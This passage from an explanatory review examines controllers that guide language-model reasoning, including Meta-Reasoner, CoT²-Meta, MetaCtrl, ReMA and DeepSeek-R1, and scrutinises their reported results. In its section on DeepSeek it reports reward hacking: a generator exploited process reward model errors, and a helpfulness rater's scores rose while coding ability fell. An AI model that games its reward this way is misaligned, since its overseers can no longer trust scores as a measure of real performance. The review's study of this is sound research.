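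The efficiency figures raise a similar doubt. Sui and colleagues report that Meta-Reasoner took about 30 percent less time than comparable methods. But their average token counts are identical for five different generators, including two reasoning models, which would not happen if each had been measured separately. They list 1,728.9 tokens per problem for every generator, and 153.68 when the generator answers directly.

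In a more useful test, another group, Zhang and colleagues, rebuilt Meta-Reasoner from its published description to compare it with their own controller, AutoMR. Every method could use up to 1,024 tokens per problem. On MATH-500, Meta-Reasoner raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8 percent with a plain chain of thought to 44.4 percent, and that of a Qwen model of the same size from 61.6 to 65.4 percent. These gains are far smaller than the jump from 4 to 89 percent in the original comparison.

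The benefit may disappear for a generator that already checks its own work. Sui and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3 percent on MATH-500 and 55.5 percent on the 2024 AIME with their controller. When DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, it reported 92.8 and 55.5 percent without a controller.

### The bandit or the wider choice of advice?

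Sui and colleagues also tested versions of the controller with parts removed or replaced, all with GPT-4o-mini:

| How the controller picks advice | Strategies used (game / TheoremQA) | Game of 24 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, three fixed strategies | 3 / 3 | 65% | 72.3% |
| Bandit, five fixed strategies | 5 / 5 | 72% | 79.2% |
| Language model picks directly, no bandit | not given | 82% | 80.7% |
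| Bandit, with invented strategies | 14 / 21 | 89% | 84.1% |

A language model that chose strategies directly beat a bandit limited to five fixed strategies by 10 points on the game and 1.5 on TheoremQA. Letting the bandit use invented strategies raised its scores by 17 and 5 points. Replacing the language model's direct choice with the bandit added only 7 and 3.4 points. On these figures, having more strategies available matters more than learning which one to pick.

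The comparison lacks a fourth case, in which a language model picks directly from the same five fixed strategies. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the direct picker's lead comes from better choices and how much from having more strategies to choose from. The invented advice may also do more than name a strategy. The prompt for the model that writes it includes instructions to check facts, look for logical errors and identify the key insights the generator should focus on. A second model that does all this is helping to solve the problem, which may account for some of the 17 points.

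The paper gives conflicting scores for the fixed bandit, which leaves even the main comparison uncertain. To test how sensitive the results are to the reward settings, Sui and colleagues switched off the invented strategies and ran the fixed bandit five times. They report that it averaged 89.0 and 84.1 percent, the same as the full system, which would mean that the invented strategies add nothing. But according to the table above, the fixed bandit should have scored around 72 and 79 percent.

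The progress report seems to matter about as much as the bandit. When the controller read the full chain of thought instead of the progress report, accuracy fell from 89 to 85 percent on the game and from 84.1 to 79.4 percent on TheoremQA.

### CoT²-Meta: strategies inside a search tree

Meta-Reasoner follows a single chain. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoT²-Meta*, put the choice of strategy inside a tree search. Their system needs no training. The same language model, Claude 4.5 by default, writes the steps and scores them, and a program with fixed thresholds serves as the controller. It has five actions:

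| Action | What it does | When the controller uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Continues a prefix in up to three ways: directly, by decomposing the problem, or by verifying the work so far | The prefix has the highest selection score |
| Prune | Drops the branch | Its value is below 0.35 |
| Repair | Keeps the steps before the first weak one and rewrites the rest | A step scores below 0.5 |
| Stop | Returns the answer | The value reaches 0.90 |
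| Abstain | Withholds the answer, or takes a vote among 16 new solutions | The best value is still below a set level, 0.6 or 0.8 in the tests |

Repair is backtracking with a calculated target. It can go back past several steps at once.

"Value" has a looser meaning here than the probability of success. The verifier gives each step three scores from 0 to 1: whether it fits the problem, whether it is logically sound, and whether it detects or corrects an earlier mistake. The controller combines them with the model's stated confidence in the whole solution:

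step score = 0.2 × fit + 0.5 × logic + 0.3 × correction

value = 0.6 × average step score + 0.4 × confidence

If the verifier follows the definition of correction, these weights make the controller use its whole budget on a solution with no mistakes, while one with corrected mistakes can finish early. A perfect step with no earlier mistake to correct gets 1 for fit, 1 for logic and 0 for correction, so its score is 0.7. A solution made only of such steps has a value of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82 even at full confidence, which is too low for the controller to stop. The system used an average of 15.2 of its 16 permitted calls, which is consistent with rarely stopping early.

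To choose the next prefix, the controller adds an exploration bonus much like the one in Monte Carlo tree search:

selection score = value + 1.25 × √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*v* + 1))

*N* is the number of selections so far and *v* is the number of visits to this prefix. The bonus is large enough that, after three selections, an unvisited prefix with value 0.6 outranks one with value 0.8 and one visit.

### Matched budgets and mismatched scores

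Ma and colleagues gave every search method 16 model calls per problem, counting calls for scoring, repair and confidence checks as well as writing. This is stricter than the common practice of leaving verifier calls out of the count, but it leaves little room for tree search. If each new branch takes one call to write, one to score and one to ask for confidence, expanding a prefix in all three ways takes nine calls, so 16 calls allow fewer than two such expansions.

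A limit on calls counts a short check the same as a long passage of reasoning, but CoT²-Meta also used fewer tokens. It averaged 5,280 tokens per problem on MATH, compared with 9,472 for a majority vote among 16 solutions and 13,990 for the strongest baseline, a tree search called ReST-MCTS*.

CoT²-Meta scored 92.8 percent on MATH, and ReST-MCTS* scored 89.2. Across 15 benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, the averages were 79.3 and 76.3. However, Ma and colleagues report a second set of MATH results, from 500 problems, with much lower scores at the same budget:

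| Method | Main results | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 78.5% | 50.2% |
| Majority vote among 16 | 84.2% | 62.1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 87.4% | 68.7% |
| ReST-MCTS* | 89.2% | 74.2% |
| CoT²-Meta | 92.8% | 77.1% |

Harder problems could explain the lower accuracy, but not why the average token counts are the same in both sets of results, at 1,929 for a single chain and 5,280 for CoT²-Meta. In the detailed results, CoT²-Meta reaches only 85.3 percent with 64 calls, which is lower than its accuracy with 16 calls in the main results. The order of the methods is the same in both sets, and the lead over the best baseline is similar, at 3.6 points in one and 2.9 in the other.

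Even the higher baselines look too low for the models involved. Claude 4.5 without a controller scores 78.5 percent here, while Wen and colleagues measured 92.2 percent on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 70.8 percent here, although DeepSeek reported 90.2 percent on MATH-500 for the original V3 in 2024. The 2,048-token limit on each generation call may have cut solutions short, or the program that extracts answers may have missed some. Part of the controller's gain could therefore come from recovering accuracy that the generator lost because of the test setup.

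### Which parts of CoT²-Meta matter

Taking out any one component lowered the main MATH score of 92.8 percent:

| Change | MATH | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring of steps | 86.5% | 6,120 |
| Value based on confidence alone | 87.8% | 6,430 |
| No pruning | 88.2% | 9,850 |
| Repair every solution | 88.5% | 8,920 |
| Value based on step scores alone | 89.5% | 5,840 |

Ma and colleagues also test a version without the tree, which scores 78.5 percent, and conclude that the tree matters most. That version makes one call and scores exactly the same as the single chain of thought on all three benchmarks they tested. It also lacks the verifier, pruning and repair, so the comparison can't show what the tree alone contributes.

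Their test of repair is better controlled. On the 500 problems, the system scored 73.4 percent without repair. Generating extra branches with the tokens that repair would have used raised this to 74.6 percent, and selective repair raised it to 77.1 percent. For the same number of tokens, repair scored 2.5 points higher than extra branches, a difference of about 12 problems.

Much of the benefit came from choosing when to repair. Selective repair fixed 42.5 percent of the wrong solutions it was applied to and spoiled 11.6 percent of the right ones. When the controller repaired everything, it fixed 18.2 percent and spoiled 31.4 percent. By the break-even calculation applied earlier to Tyen and colleagues' puzzles, repairing everything helps only if fewer than 37 percent of the solutions are initially right, while selective repair helps up to about 79 percent.

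CoT²-Meta failed on 115 problems. In 67 of them, every method failed and the generator never produced valid reasoning. The search ran out of budget in 21, the verifier ranked a wrong solution above a right one in 16, and the controller pruned a branch that would have succeeded in 11. With the same generator, a perfect controller and verifier could have raised accuracy from 77 percent to at most about 87 percent.

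### Meta-R1: a small model advises a large one

A controller model can be smaller than the generator it advises. In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) paired reasoning models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a controller of 1.5 or 3 billion.

Before the generator starts, the small model restates the problem as known facts, a goal and constraints. It also rates the difficulty as easy, medium or hard. The rating determines the reasoning style (full chain of thought, terse notes or almost no reasoning) and the maximum number of steps.

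While the generator works, a program counts certain words in each chunk of text. A high count of words like "let" and "assume" triggers a check for factual errors, and a high count of words like "wait" and "alternatively" triggers a check for loops or aimless switching. The program also starts a check if too many chunks pass without one. If the small model confirms a problem, it writes a short diagnosis and a suggestion. The program then forces these words into the generator's output, one token at a time, so the generator continues as if it had written them. At the step limit, the program inserts a sentence that ends the reasoning and asks for the answer.

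With the 14-billion-parameter generator and the smallest controller, average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME rose from 84.0 to 85.7 percent, and average length fell from 5,691 to 3,831 tokens. The gain on the AIME, from 64.4 to 66.7 percent, is less than one problem, and DeepSeek reported 69.7 percent for the unaided model. Dong and colleagues also advertise improvements of up to 27.3 percent, but that figure is a relative gain over one baseline, a model trained to keep its answers short.

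The token savings are more convincing, and they come from the planning and the step limit. Without the monitoring stage, the system used even fewer tokens on MATH-500 (2,770 instead of 2,903), but its score fell from 94.5 to 93.8 percent. The small model's advice during the solution therefore helped solve about three or four more problems out of 500. Larger advisors hardly helped. In one comparison, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters raised accuracy by 0.1 points and token use by 18.6 percent.

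### AutoMR: learning a plan for each problem

Meta-Reasoner and Meta-R1 both call another language model during reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' AutoMR instead uses a small network that reads the generator's hidden states, so its controller makes no extra language-model calls. AutoMR has no separate verifier.

AutoMR represents a solution as a graph of steps, with each link labelled by a strategy. Before each new step, a network goes through the earlier steps from newest to oldest. It either links each one to the new step with a strategy, such as "reflect" or "recall", or leaves the two unconnected. The generator then writes the new step from the linked steps and the prompts for the chosen strategies. A step can build on two separate branches, which a tree doesn't allow. If the network links the new step to nothing, the generator stops and answers.

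To train the network, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 such graphs for each of about 5,000 MATH problems, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The generator itself stayed unchanged. These are the MATH-500 results for the two 3-billion-parameter generators, with 1,024 tokens per problem:

| Controller | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain chain of thought) | 36.8% | 61.6% |
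| One learned plan for every problem | 37.2% | 60.2% |
| Meta-Reasoner | 44.4% | 65.4% |
| A plan for each problem, fixed in advance | 50.0% | 66.2% |
| AutoMR, which plans as the solution develops | 50.2% | 69.6% |

Using the same plan for every problem was no better than using no controller. Fitting the plan to the problem accounted for nearly all of the gain with Llama and more than half of it with Qwen. Choosing strategies during the solution, in response to what the generator had written, added another 0.2 points with Llama and 3.4 with Qwen. On science questions from another benchmark, it added 3.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. This is some of the clearest evidence that changing strategy midway helps, though the effect is modest.

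The gain also depends on the generator's token limit. With Qwen3-8B and a limit of about 2,000 tokens, AutoMR raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.4 to 81.8 percent. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.2 percent, a difference of six problems. Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model, and with enough tokens it may make many of the same changes of approach by itself.

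## Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A controller can also learn by trial and error. It makes decisions, a program checks the final answer, and training raises the probability of decisions that led to correct answers. AutoMR's small network learned to pick strategies this way. Other projects have trained larger controllers, or trained the controller and the generator together.

### Learning from the final answer

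Designers choose what the controller reads before each decision (the *state*), such as the problem and the latest step. They also choose its options (the *actions*), how to compute a numerical *reward* from the result, and which model's weights to update. Most freeze the generator and train only the controller.

GRPO, a common training method, samples several solutions to the same problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and one solution in four is right. The average is −0.5, so the right solution is 1.5 above it and the others are 0.5 below. Training then reinforces every decision in the right solution equally, even if only one of 30 decisions helped and some did harm.

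Training a controller by reinforcement learning involves working out which of its decisions helped, which is the *credit assignment* problem. Useful decisions stand out only after the effects of harmless and harmful ones have averaged out over many problems. *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking* (2025) describes a second difficulty for models that write their own control instructions. These instructions make up a tiny share of the text, so the rest of the solution dilutes their effect on training. The paper's remedy is to give each stretch of reasoning and its control text a separate reward, and to update the model only on the control text.

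### A navigator with 2,566 parameters

Hao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL of Thoughts*, trained a controller so small that it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the generator. This "navigator" doesn't read the solution. The generator rates its own work on seven points, such as whether the calculation is correct and how close the solution is, and the navigator picks an action from those ratings:

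| Action | What the generator does |
|---|---|
| Reason one step | Continues |
| Decompose | Splits the task into subtasks and solves them in turn |
| Debate | Proposes several plans, picks one and takes a step |
| Refine | Reviews and revises the current step |
| Terminate | Gives the final answer |

Debate comes close to switching strategy. Refine resembles backtracking, but it can't go back past the current step.

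During training, the navigator's reward came from both final answers and the Math-Shepherd PRM, which scored the result of every action. Hao and colleagues trained the navigator on MATH problems that the generator, Qwen2.5-14B, had failed to solve directly. The finished system takes at most five actions per run and combines three runs per problem.

The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.9 percent with the navigator and 33.5 percent with a majority vote among four solutions. On MATH, Qwen2.5-14B scored only slightly higher with the navigator (80.4 percent) than with the vote (80.0 percent).

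The navigator also worked with generators it had not trained with. Qwen2.5-14B scored 81.5 percent on MATH with a navigator trained with Llama, slightly more than with its own. Llama scored 56.6 percent with Qwen's navigator and 53.6 percent with its own. The navigator had therefore learned something about when to use each action that was not specific to one model. Replacing the ratings with random values lowered accuracy below that of direct answering, so the navigator did depend on them.

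The team also used Qwen2.5-7B to compare ways of choosing the actions. The figures are averages over GSM8K, GPQA and a set of commonsense questions. The majority-vote average is calculated from the paper's main results.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.9% |
| Fixed sequence of actions | 65.2% |
| Language model picks each action | 67.2% |
| Navigator trained with an outcome reward model | 69.1% |
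| Majority vote among four solutions | 69.8% |
| Navigator trained with the PRM | 72.2% |

Scoring every action added three points over scoring outcomes. Without those step scores, the navigator did no better than a simple vote.

Wrong self-ratings also limit the system. A manual check found that 82 of 100 ratings were accurate. In one failure, the generator rated a wrong equation as correct, so the navigator chose to debate new plans instead of refining the equation. In another, the navigator chose to refine a correct step, and the generator replaced it with a wrong one.

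### ReMA and the lazy solver

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains both a planning agent, which writes instructions, and a reasoning agent, which carries them out. In the simpler version, the planning agent writes one plan and the reasoning agent then writes the whole solution. The two agents start as copies of the same model. Training alternates between them, updating one while the other stays fixed, and rewards both mainly for the final answer.

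Across seven mathematics benchmarks, ReMA averaged 1.3 to 3.7 points more than a single model trained by reinforcement learning, depending on the base model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the 2.6-point lead came entirely from seven problems in two small contest sets. On the other five benchmarks, ReMA averaged half a point less than the single model.

A planner trained this way may also learn to do nothing. In one experiment, planners could break a problem into parts, simplify it or leave it unchanged. A 1-billion-parameter planner soon left every problem unchanged. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for badly formatted instructions. An 8-billion-parameter planner learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

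In the longer version of ReMA, the agents take turns, so the planner can react to the work so far. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts. Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55 to 70 percent, but under certain limits on the number and length of turns, the model collapsed into endless repetition or empty replies.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a subtler failure in this version. The reasoning agent became lazy, often returning a blank or copying the planner's text, and the planner ended up solving the problem itself. They measured each agent's influence by blocking attention to that agent's text and recording how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.0 percent before training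 to 74.4 percent after it.

They trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each solution's signal by its number of turns. Each turn gets half of the signal in a correct two-turn solution but only a sixth in a correct six-turn one, so training reinforces each turn of the shorter solution three times as strongly. Early in training, conversations with blank replies tended to be short, so the division favored them.

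Zhang and colleagues also write that short failed conversations get a milder penalty than long ones. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty per turn larger. The bias toward short conversations must therefore come from the successful ones.

The proposed fix, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds a reward for text that influences the next step. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart from the planner's instructions.

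Each restart gets its own reward. Once the solution is finished, the program hides the discarded work and recalculates how likely the model was to write its final step. If the answer is right, the restart earns a bonus when hiding the discarded work makes the final step more likely, because that work was hindering the model. If the answer is wrong, the restart earns a bonus when the final step becomes less likely. In the opposite cases, it gets a penalty.

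| Average over seven mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents without training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Single model trained by reinforcement learning | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Here ReMA does worse than the single model, whereas Wan and colleagues found the opposite with the simpler version and different training problems. Training Dr. MAMR without restarts lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 1.8 points on the two larger benchmarks in that test. This is direct evidence that a trained system can gain slightly from choosing to discard its work, although in Dr. MAMR the generator makes that choice, not the controller.

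### MetaCtrl: control over effort

Wen and colleagues kept the two roles apart. Their controller, MetaCtrl, has 4 billion parameters and directs a frozen reasoning model. At each pause, it reads the latest step and picks one of four actions:

| Action | What the controller adds to the generator's text |
|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing |
| Fast | A request to keep only the essential derivation |
| Skip | A request to reach the answer with minimal reasoning |
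| Stop | A request to state the conclusion and finish |

All four regulate effort. None of them deletes a step or suggests another method, so MetaCtrl can neither backtrack nor switch strategy.

The reward favors short solutions only when they are right. A wrong answer earns −1 at any length. A right answer earns 1 plus a bonus, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest correct solution in the group to 0 for the longest. Training used groups of eight, but four are enough to show the effect:

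| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,000 | 1.50 | +0.81 |
| Right | 3,000 | 1.25 | +0.56 |
| Right | 4,000 | 1.00 | +0.31 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1.00 | −1.69 |

The wrong solution gets no bonus for being the shortest. But the bonus depends on relative length, so if the only two correct solutions had 2,000 and 2,010 tokens, the ten-token difference would be worth the full 0.5.

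The controller mostly learned not to intervene in the generator's reasoning. On the hardest MATH problems, it initially chose "fast" 87 percent of the time and "continue" less than 1 percent, but after training it chose "continue" 77 percent of the time. It chose "stop" more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

The controller trained with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues report that it raised this model's average accuracy by 4.7 points and cut the length of its output by 53.3 percent. Their main tables, which cover four benchmarks per generator, give slightly different figures:

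| Generator | Accuracy alone | With MetaCtrl | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −53.7% |

The savings carried over to all three generators that were not used in training. Running time also fell by about half or more, even with both models on one GPU.

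The accuracy gains are less certain. The 32-billion-parameter model did not improve on average, and the 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 6.7 points on the 2024 AIME amounts to two more problems solved. With four other reward settings, the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 30.7 and 44.0 percent on the AIME, below the 50.0 percent it reached without a controller.

The baseline was also low. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 percent on MATH-500 without MetaCtrl and 88.0 percent with it, both below the 92.8 percent DeepSeek reported. Wen and colleagues had the generator always pick the most probable token, which can leave reasoning models stuck repeating themselves. MetaCtrl may have gained some accuracy by interrupting loops that ordinary sampling would have avoided.

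Training the controller mattered. The 7-billion-parameter generator did worse when larger models that had not been trained for the task replaced MetaCtrl. With the best of these, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the generator averaged 7.6 points lower over five benchmarks than with MetaCtrl, and lower than it scored alone. Several of the large models cut the work on hard problems too short.

### Cognitive Demand Steering: no training at all

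In *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Scoville, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a controller doesn't need training if it has a good description of what remains to be done. Their controller is a prompted language model, and the system has no reward function.

A language model first rates the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or finding the relevant information, and keeps the four highest. In each round, it estimates how much of each demand remains, looks for contradictions and loops, and lists missing facts and useful checks. The controller then writes a free-form instruction instead of picking one from a fixed list, and the generator carries it out. This repeats for up to 12 rounds.

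The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The version without demand ratings always works at maximum effort.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 69.9% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| Meta-Reasoner | 81.8% | 77.1% | 69.4% |
| Cognitive Demand Steering without demand ratings | 83.9% | 78.7% | 70.9% |
| Cognitive Demand Steering | 84.2% | 79.2% | 71.8% |

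The full system beat Meta-Reasoner by two points or slightly more, but the ratings it is named after added less than one point. The paper's reported average gain of 21.9 percent over direct answers relies on doubtful baselines. For example, GPT-5.4 scored only 41.2 percent on MATH-500 when it answered directly.

In one programming problem, about swapping two pieces on a network, the system began with a textbook algorithm that finds two separate paths. A later check found networks where the pieces could share part of a path, so the controller dropped the algorithm and the system found a different solution. Such changes of method probably explain little of the average gain with Gemini, because it finished about 96 percent of the problems in one round.

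### What final answers can teach about changing strategy

*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) models a solver that may switch approach after a failed attempt, and shows why switching can help even when the solver usually starts with the better approach. Suppose approach A succeeds on 40 percent of attempts and approach B on 10 percent, and the solver starts with A 60 percent of the time without knowing which is better. One failure lowers the chance that it is using the better approach from 60 to 50 percent, and a second lowers it to 40 percent, so the solver should then switch.

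A controller can in principle learn to switch strategies after two failures from rewards for correct final answers, because solutions that switch at that point will be right more often. The controller also has to recognize a failed attempt, which requires a verifier or clear signs in the text.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding correct answers teaches models to backtrack. *BODHI* (2026) tested models in about 2,500 dead ends where they could reach the goal only by undoing the last move. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate another model's solutions gave backtracking zero probability in 2,422 cases. With reinforcement learning, the number fell to 1,824, still most of the dead ends.

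A controller often learns nothing from hard problems, where a new strategy would help most, because every solution in the group is wrong and gets the same reward. Rare actions are also hard to learn. If the controller switches strategy in one solution out of a hundred, only about 8 percent of groups of eight solutions contain a switch.

Training a model on examples first can make reinforcement learning work where it would otherwise fail. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone failed on Sudoku. Its proposed method first trains the model on constructed solutions that enter a wrong branch, return to the last valid decision and continue from there, up to ten times per puzzle.

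*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly trains a separate controller, which names a strategy at each step and writes the opening words of the next step. The controller first learns from constructed examples, then reinforcement learning penalizes it for overthinking and for stopping too early. The paper reports competitive accuracy with far fewer tokens. When Wen and colleagues reran it with the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was a point lower than without a controller, but they had set the token budgets themselves. Neither result isolates the effect of changing strategy. AutoMR's comparison does, and it showed a modest gain from choosing strategies during the solution.

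A reward for brevity can also work against careful control. When Wen and colleagues gave MetaCtrl a fifth action, "check", its solutions became longer and its accuracy fell on every benchmark. Every check uses tokens, but it raises the reward only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. On easy problems, all eight solutions are often right, so their rewards differ only by length.

Trying both actions from the same prefix would make credit assignment much clearer. If one of eight rollouts succeeds after "continue" and four of eight succeed after "switch", the difference comes from that decision or from chance, not from the rest of the solution. This takes 16 complete continuations per decision, or 480 for a solution with 30 decisions. Running the comparison only where the verifier reports a problem could avoid most of them.

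## Reasoning models that backtrack without a separate verifier

Reinforcement learning on final answers can train a controller, but it can also train the generator to check and redirect its own work. A reasoning model writes its steps, its doubts about them and its decisions to try something else in one chain of thought. No outside program pauses the model or deletes its text. When the model backtracks, it resumes from an earlier point in the argument, and the failed attempt stays in its context.

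### Training on searches, dead ends included

Language models mostly learn from finished solutions, which leave out the attempts that failed. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) included failed attempts in the training data. They used Countdown, a form of the Game of 24 in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle. A program used 12 simple strategies to search for solutions to 500,000 puzzles and wrote out each search as text, including the moves back to earlier nodes.

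In one puzzle, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A clean solution has three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The written-out search starts with 74 − 44 = 30 and soon lists 36 − 24 = 12 as a possible next move, but it explores four other branches before returning to that move and reaching 30 − 12 = 18.

The team trained two models with 250 million parameters from scratch, one on clean solutions to all the puzzles and one on the searches, only 57 percent of which had succeeded. On new puzzles, the model trained on solutions solved 25.7 percent and the model trained on searches solved 51.3 percent. Further training that rewarded correct solutions added 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 4 percent of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 original strategies had solved, so they had learned slightly more than their examples contained.

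Each model had one attempt per puzzle, and a search takes far more text than three lines of arithmetic. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to search in writing, but not that searching this way is the best use of the computation. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), puts a failed search before each step of the best solution, so the training text shows how the model might have reached that step from its own dead ends.

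### Meta Chain-of-Thought

In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a model has to learn the search behind a solution in order to solve hard problems. They call this search the solution's Meta Chain-of-Thought.

The main example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns around one point of a finite set until it hits another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes a few sentences and begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half. Only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it, mostly by drawing cases and experimenting. Others tried standard tools that didn't work.

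Nothing in the problem suggests that opening line, and its purpose becomes clear only later in the proof. A model trained on published proofs has to write that line first, without the experiments that would lead to it. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the model should write out the experiments too.

They give two reasons for putting the search inside one model instead of running a tree search around it. The model has access to all its earlier attempts, which should help it avoid repeating them. Training can also change how the model searches, while a tree search follows the rule its designers chose. They speculate that such training could lead to entirely new ways of solving problems.

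They cite an experiment in which a 124-million-parameter model learned from solutions with deliberate errors, each followed by a "back" marker and the correct step. Its accuracy on hard problems rose from 78 to 94 percent. Their evidence for larger models was weaker. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to revise its solutions, it learned to make more attempts at hard problems (5.8 on average, against 2.5 for easy ones), but their best run improved accuracy by only 2 percent. Realistic examples of search were also expensive to produce. Monte Carlo tree search on a single problem used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

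Xiang and colleagues also read the output of OpenAI's o1 and an early version of DeepSeek-R1. Its repetitions and abrupt returns to earlier points resembled a written-out tree search, and they guessed that the developers had trained the models on examples of search.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to check itself

DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), appeared the same month and showed that reinforcement learning could produce this behavior without such examples. The first model it describes, R1-Zero, was trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and the output had the required format. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and the model began to check its work and change its approach within a solution.

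DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. This increase probably overstates the change in behavior, because the list includes "but" and "however", and the solutions also became much longer. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common after step 8,000, which may be partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution at step 8,200.

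The base model might already have seen text written by other reasoning models. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without that exposure, although these scores don't measure how much the model backtracked.

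R1 first learned from thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Between its two rounds of reinforcement learning, it trained on a much larger set of examples, which also covered tasks such as writing. It scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, twice the score of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model.

DeepSeek argues that independent attempts can't replace the ability to backtrack. On a collection of 2024 contest problems, R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o solutions helped little, even though the 16 together used more tokens than one R1 solution. But the two models differ in much more than backtracking, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of R1's lead comes from backtracking.

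### Why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards and tree search

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs) and Monte Carlo tree search. It had three problems with PRMs. First, general reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step. Second, automatic labels could be unsatisfactory, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. Third, the generator learned to exploit the PRM's mistakes, and retraining the PRM to prevent this took more computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

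DeepSeek tried tree search, hoping to repeat the success of the Go program AlphaGo, where search produced better training data and training then improved the search. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how many branches could grow from each node, which sometimes left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model to guide every step, and an accurate one was hard to train.

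This account has influenced the field, but it is brief and gives no scores for the failed attempts. The paper's example of reward hacking involves a different kind of verifier, a model that rates helpfulness. That model's scores rose while the generator got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't show that these methods can't work. Guan and colleagues' rStar-Math, published in the same month, improved steadily over four rounds of tree search.

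### Switching too early

A model that controls its own search can also search badly. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how often R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview change approach. They used a language model to divide each solution into "thoughts", starting a new one wherever the approach changed. Wrong solutions contained about three times as many tokens as correct ones and changed approach about five times as often. In one case, QwQ went through 25 thoughts, although the first could have led to the answer.

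They call this *underthinking*, and measure it by how much of a wrong solution comes after the first good idea:

underthinking = average of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens)

In the example, the first thought ends after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the underthinking score is 0.95. A wrong solution with no correct thought scores 0, since the model abandoned nothing useful. On the 2024 AIME, R1 averaged 0.37 and QwQ 0.65. On the hardest MATH problems, R1 was more accurate than QwQ but had a higher underthinking score, 0.65 against 0.58.

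The paper also reports that over 70 percent of wrong solutions contained at least one correct thought, but the method used to identify correct thoughts could inflate this figure. Two language models judged the thoughts after being given the right answer, and a thought counted as correct if either model was fully confident in it. In a test on 90 examples, this method counted 18 percent of the wrong thoughts as correct. If such errors are independent, a solution with ten thoughts, all wrong, has an 86 percent chance of appearing to contain a correct one.

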